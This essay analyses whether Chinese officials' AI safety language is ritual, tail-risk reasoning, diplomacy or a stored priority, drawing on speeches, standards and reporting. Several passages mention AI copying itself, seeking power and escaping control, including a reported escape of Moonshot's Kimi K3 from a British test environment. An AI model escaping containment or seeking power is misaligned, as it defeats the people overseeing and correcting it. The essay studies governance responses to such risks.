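Experts disagree about how well China would cope if something went badly wrong. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia thinks the government's control over infrastructure and business might help it respond faster than the United States. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that either government is ready for a real loss of control, The News International reported. The control Su describes already exists for other purposes. Beijing could use it to order a data centre to shut down, but someone would first have to notice the problem and identify the right data centre.

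## Is the bottom-line language on AI ritual or tail-risk reasoning?

A tail risk is an improbable outcome so damaging that it may deserve costly preparation. If a country has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 units of wealth, its expected loss is the chance multiplied by the loss, or 1,000. An even chance of losing 200 units has an expected loss of only 100. By this measure, the country should be willing to pay ten times as much to remove the rare danger, although the common one is 500 times as likely.

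Officials have little personal reason to act on this arithmetic. If the 1-in-1,000 chance applies to each year, an official who does nothing during a five-year term has about a 99.5% chance of seeing no disaster. The result also depends on a guess, because nobody can measure the chance of an AI disaster precisely enough to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 10,000, the rare disaster has an expected loss of 100, the same as the coin toss.

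If China's leaders were reasoning about AI in this way, outsiders might expect to see four things:

- Officials describe a specific disaster, such as a model that copies itself onto outside computers.
- The government spends money on preventing it before any accident.
- A threshold triggers action. For example, a company may not release a model that has escaped from a test environment.
- Leaders accept some cost to growth, such as a delay to a profitable product.

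These signs are narrower than the five signs of follow-through. A fine for an unlabelled AI video shows that officials enforce a rule, but it has nothing to do with rare disasters.

On the ritual view, officials use bottom-line language about AI because the Party eventually uses it about everything. This view rests on four premises: the Party uses the same words for many risks, officials have to repeat them, the words describe no AI disaster, and the rules that follow mostly protect political control.

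### The same words for every risk

Chinese officials have also used bottom-line language about floods, tariffs and state firms, so it is not special to AI. Even the more technical wording of April 2025, about monitoring, warning and emergency response, is not limited to AI. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), Xi told the country's scientists on 8 July to improve all three for security risks from science and technology in general.

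But stock language can still give officials work to do, and its place in a document can suggest what kind. The July 2024 plenum's call for a system to oversee AI safety appeared in a subsection on public security. Sheehan (2024) notes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that this subsection also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, while a separate section deals with AI-generated content. Sheehan concludes that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind rather than censorship.

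That careful reading makes the plenum's sentence more than a catch-all, but it does not identify the threat. An official explainer published with the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A later article in People's Daily came closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers by calling for "frontier safety technology" for large models.

The plenum's call was only partly carried out. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, many observers expected it to lead to a Chinese institute that would test advanced models. Instead, the China AI Safety and Development Association appeared, which is not set up to do such testing.

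### Echoes and new phrases

Officials have to repeat what Xi says, so the fact that they repeated his language after the Shanghai speech is poor evidence that any of them worries about AI.

This argument works for subordinates but not for Xi, who decides what they repeat. He had gone years without publicly mentioning a loss of control over AI, and he has no superior who could have punished him for continuing to omit it. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) reports that in the July speech to scientists, Xi warned of an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium described his tone as moving from AI that "might go wrong" to AI that "is going wrong".

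New wording from Xi also has consequences that repeating an existing phrase does not. A ministry that wants to delay a model's release can quote him against the company developing it, and a serious accident with a Chinese model would now embarrass him personally. These consequences are modest, because Xi has committed no money and can let the phrase lapse.

Some of the wording Xi used in Shanghai was also older than it seemed. Sheehan traces the demand that AI remain under human control from the 2021 ethics code to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles that Xi introduced in October 2023. In July 2026, Xi repeated a phrase he had endorsed almost three years earlier. The wording about loss of control was newer for him, but the standards committee TC260 had already published it.

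This language started with experts and moved up, whereas we would expect pure ritual to come mostly from Xi down. That counts against the ritual view, but many ordinary formulations start the same way, as "world-class military" probably did. The upward path suggests that somebody near Xi chose these words from the ones available, but it doesn't show why.

### A disaster without a description

Wagner and Zhou observed in DigiChina that the April 2025 readout contained no concrete scenario. In Shanghai, Xi spoke of "preventing loss of control" but did not say how people might lose control or what would happen next.

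Experts and regulators below him have supplied much of the missing detail. TC260 has described AI that copies itself and seeks power. The Straits Times reports that the internet regulator's website also published an expert's explanation of the 2025 principle on loss of control. The expert described AI "breaking loose" and said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

Scientists close to the government have gone further. In a 2021 paper, Gao Wen and co-authors described an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people, and argued that the result would be catastrophic without enough countermeasures. In October 2023, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan co-wrote a paper with Western scientists, warning of human extinction and asking large technology companies to devote a third of their AI research budgets to safety.

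A vague phrase from top leaders may make it easier for people to warn about AI's risks. A scientist who warns about extinction could be accused of frightening the public or obstructing an industry the Party wants to grow. If Xi has said that AI must stay under human control, the scientist can claim to be explaining Xi's policy.

Some recent publications are consistent with this. In February 2026, China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), a conversation between a People's Daily commentator and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had signed an international call to pause large AI experiments. The headline ended with "Better slow than sorry". That July, Fudan University issued a report on risk in the age of superintelligence, with expert advisers from bodies including the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a national institute for electronics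 standards.

But Gao and Yao had begun discussing these dangers by about 2021, when the leadership had said little beyond "safe, reliable and controllable". Either that phrase gave them enough political cover, or eminent scientists did not need any. Cover would matter more to an ordinary official, but there is no good record of one using it.

Even when officials name a scenario, it may not be one in which AI escapes human control. In September 2026, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure, The Straits Times reported. An attack on the power grid or the banks would be a disaster worth preparing for, but the AI might be doing exactly what its foreign users wanted.

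### Safety for whom?

The sharpest sceptic, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, does not think the words are empty. In July 2025 Colville argued that Western observers, including Sheehan, Scott Singer and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, had mistaken a shared vocabulary for shared concerns. When Chinese regulators enforce "AI safety", Colville wrote, they put the political security of the regime first.

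Colville's main evidence is a set of standards that the CAC released in March 2025 and that took effect that November. They require developers to write at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. The questions must cover 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top of the list. Sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, test whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power.

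The China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and described the government's efforts to preserve the culture. Alibaba's model named some programmes but added praise for the government's own.

The standards are strong evidence because companies must meet them before they can legally launch a model, whereas a few questions to three chatbots are only a demonstration. Colville uses the standards to cast doubt on a December 2024 pledge by 17 Chinese companies to test their models for safety, which Singer cited as a sign of consensus with Western developers. Ten of the 17 also contributed to the CAC's standards, so Colville suspects that the pledge used "safety" in the regulator's sense.

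The overlap shows less than Colville suggests. A company can help write censorship rules because it has to and still worry about a model escaping. Whether companies keep their promises is more revealing. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed a similar international pledge in Seoul had fulfilled it, and DeepSeek was absent when companies renewed the Chinese pledge in July 2025.

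Sheehan reads the plenum document as showing that the leaders separated AI safety from control of content, which is one reply to Colville. Since Colville wrote, regulators have also issued rules on AI companions and guidelines on agents. But none of the binding rules described so far singles out loss of control.

Even if the leaders care most about political control, they could still be reasoning about tail risks. In its May 2025 white paper on national security, the State Council Information Office says that political security comes first. It lists five tasks, beginning with protecting the Party's rule and ending with making emerging fields safe and reliable. In the Swiss news article *Jetzt hat sogar China Angst vor KI*, Pejakovic (2026) writes that American technology bosses warn of human extinction, while Party officials worry about staying in power.

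*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that those officials would have their own reason to fear an AI that nobody controls, because it might end the Party's rule along with everything else. Leaders who reasoned this way would probably check what a model tells the public, and who controls it, long before they checked whether it could escape. China's rules have developed in roughly that order. Colville's evidence therefore counts more against the idea that Chinese and Western officials fear the same thing than against the idea that China's leaders fear something.

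### What would Beijing give up?

The ritual view is strongest where reducing risk would mean slowing AI development. Sheehan notes that scholars and policy advisers in China often quote a Party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Anyone who believes this will see a slowdown as a danger in itself. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina that the leadership probably regarded falling behind in AI as an existential threat.

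The saying makes the leaders' behaviour difficult to interpret. A government that faces two possible catastrophes, losing to a rival and losing control of an AI system, could think carefully about both and still decide to race if it believed that losing to the rival was more likely or that it could deal with the control problem later.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing to pace the development of the most advanced AI. The proposal seemed to offer a test of China's bottom-line language. China's foreign ministry responded within two days and called the essay's warning fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" against China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s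 calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’ tactic* (2026).

Chinese officials had good reason to reject Amodei's proposal for a slowdown, whatever they thought about AI risk. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, and wrote that the proposed measures would widen America's lead over the next three to five years, a passage quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Their response to a slowdown that set both countries back about equally would be a fairer test of whether they fear runaway AI.

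Chinese companies have recently made small concessions to safety. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6% of them. By December, Tencent had issued an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of extreme risks. DeepSeek had commissioned an outsider to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

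Moonshot's decision is the most interesting of these because it removed abilities that some customers would have paid for. Thorbecke thinks pressure is growing inside China as well as abroad, but does not report that any regulator ordered the change. Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed, which may be prudent but could also earn it more money. To get credit for accepting slower growth, the state itself would need to impose the restrictions that cause it.

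The China AI Safety and Development Association's founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that might cause a catastrophe. This is the right idea, but AI Frontiers found that the association had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own, so it was poorly equipped to set a threshold or notice when a model crossed one.

### Words for foreigners

Perhaps the language is mainly diplomatic. Xiaomeng Lu wrote in DigiChina that as Chinese models catch up, China's leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign audiences' worries, particularly in countries where Chinese companies want customers. Lu left open whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic". Sheehan raised a similar doubt about the declaration China signed at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. It required nothing new of China, and signing helped secure a place in later discussions.

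The statements fit this reading well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building superhuman AI, collected 13 entries in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In one, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In another, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that reckless competition between countries could lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore.

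Nearly all of the 13 are speeches, agreements or comments addressed to foreigners; the clearest exception is TC260's framework. MIRI wanted to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it chose diplomatic statements. Still, Chinese officials have spoken more vividly about AI at the United Nations and in Davos than Xinhua has reported from the Politburo.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Xi gave the Shanghai speech two months after he and Trump had agreed to open government talks on AI, the first since May 2024, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted in *Foreign Policy*. The China AI Safety and Development Association had no Chinese-language website when AI Frontiers examined it.

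State media also use the risk of losing control of AI to argue against American restrictions. Global Times warned that shutting China out of AI innovation would make a loss of control more likely, according to *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*, a report by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı.

The official translation of the Shanghai speech is a more direct test, because it shows what foreigners were supposed to read. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, appears in Chinese and English side by side, and the two versions differ in several places:

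| Chinese text, translated literally | Official English |
|---|---|
| China always gives equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重) | "China lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |
| Promote building (推动构建) laws and a warning system | "Put in place" laws and a warning system |
| Build a firm safety bottom line (筑牢安全底线) | "Strengthen the line of security" |
| Always under human control | "Always under human control" |

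The first two changes make Xi sound keener on safety in English than in Chinese, as one would expect if the message were for foreigners. But the English omits the bottom-line phrase entirely, and Chinese diplomats would surely have translated it if they had wanted to impress foreigners with it. The words about human control may well be aimed abroad, while the bottom-line phrase seems to matter mostly to readers of Chinese. A translator's preference for smooth English could also explain some of these differences.

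Xi's speech to scientists on 8 July is harder to explain as diplomacy. His audience was Chinese, and Xinhua's English report omits his warning about a double-edged sword. Editors would be unlikely to cut a message meant for foreigners. The Party also waited four months to publish his January warning to the Politburo about loss of control. A foreign audience explains much of what Chinese diplomats say, but not why Xi has raised the subject at home.

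### A priority in storage

The language may also be both ritual and strategy, because repeating a phrase can preserve a priority until officials need to act on it. On this reading, leaders worry about more dangers than they can deal with in any year, so they put a phrase about each one into speeches and plans, and officials repeat it. Most of the time, little else happens. But the phrase keeps the subject respectable, and a few specialists work out the details in standards and frameworks. When something goes wrong, a ministry already has approved wording, a draft and people who understand the problem.

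The history of "human control" is consistent with this. The experts adopted the phrase first, then Xi did, and years later the May 2026 guidelines on agents turned a version of it into practical advice.

As stated, however, the mixed reading could fit any history. Inaction would mean that a priority is stored for later, and action would mean that leaders have retrieved it. The reading also has to account for failures such as the dredging of the Hai River, which stayed unfinished through years of floods and slogans about prevention. To be testable, it needs a criterion, set in advance, for what prompts leaders to retrieve a priority.

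Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that since 2017, China's AI policy has moved in cycles between control and growth, depending on how leaders view the country's technological position and economy. In Lu's account, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and paid more attention once those models approached the frontier. This suggests that leaders would act on a stored warning when they felt technologically secure or when an accident forced them to, and would neglect it when they felt behind.

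The escape of Moonshot's Kimi K3 from a British test environment in August 2026 was a small shock of this kind. If the mixed reading is right, the promised AI law should arrive sooner and contain more about escaped models than it would have without the escape. It is not yet clear whether either will happen.

### Predictions that separate the readings

Most of the evidence so far fits more than one reading, so what each one rules out is more useful.

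| Reading | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Ritual | Officials use the phrases as often after a serious AI incident as before it, and drop them once Xi prefers another, without any change in their work |
| Tail-risk reasoning | Before any serious accident in China, the government pays for drills and tests against a named disaster, and holds back a profitable model that fails |
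| Foreign audience | Warnings grow stronger before summits and in English, stay weak in materials for cadres, and fade if talks with the United States collapse |
| Stored priority | Years of repetition with little action, then binding rules within months of a shock, in wording that experts had already prepared |

If "safety" chiefly means the security of the regime, as in Colville's version of scepticism, we would expect regulators to punish a company more quickly and severely when its chatbot gives a forbidden answer than when its model breaks out of a test.

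Observers can distinguish tail-risk reasoning from a stored priority only before a bad accident, because either would likely bring money and rules afterward. A drill published before an accident would be strong evidence of tail-risk reasoning. The lack of one is only weak evidence against it, since ministries can keep drills secret.

The promised AI law should be easier to check. If it required companies to test unreleased models, which the current rules exempt, and to report escapes to a regulator, it would slow Chinese developers and do little to control what the public reads. Such a law would be hard to explain as ritual or censorship. If it came before a serious accident in China, it would also favour tail-risk reasoning over a stored priority. If the law covers only public services, as the earlier rules do, it would not rule out any of the four readings, and the sceptics' case would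 remain the stronger one for now.
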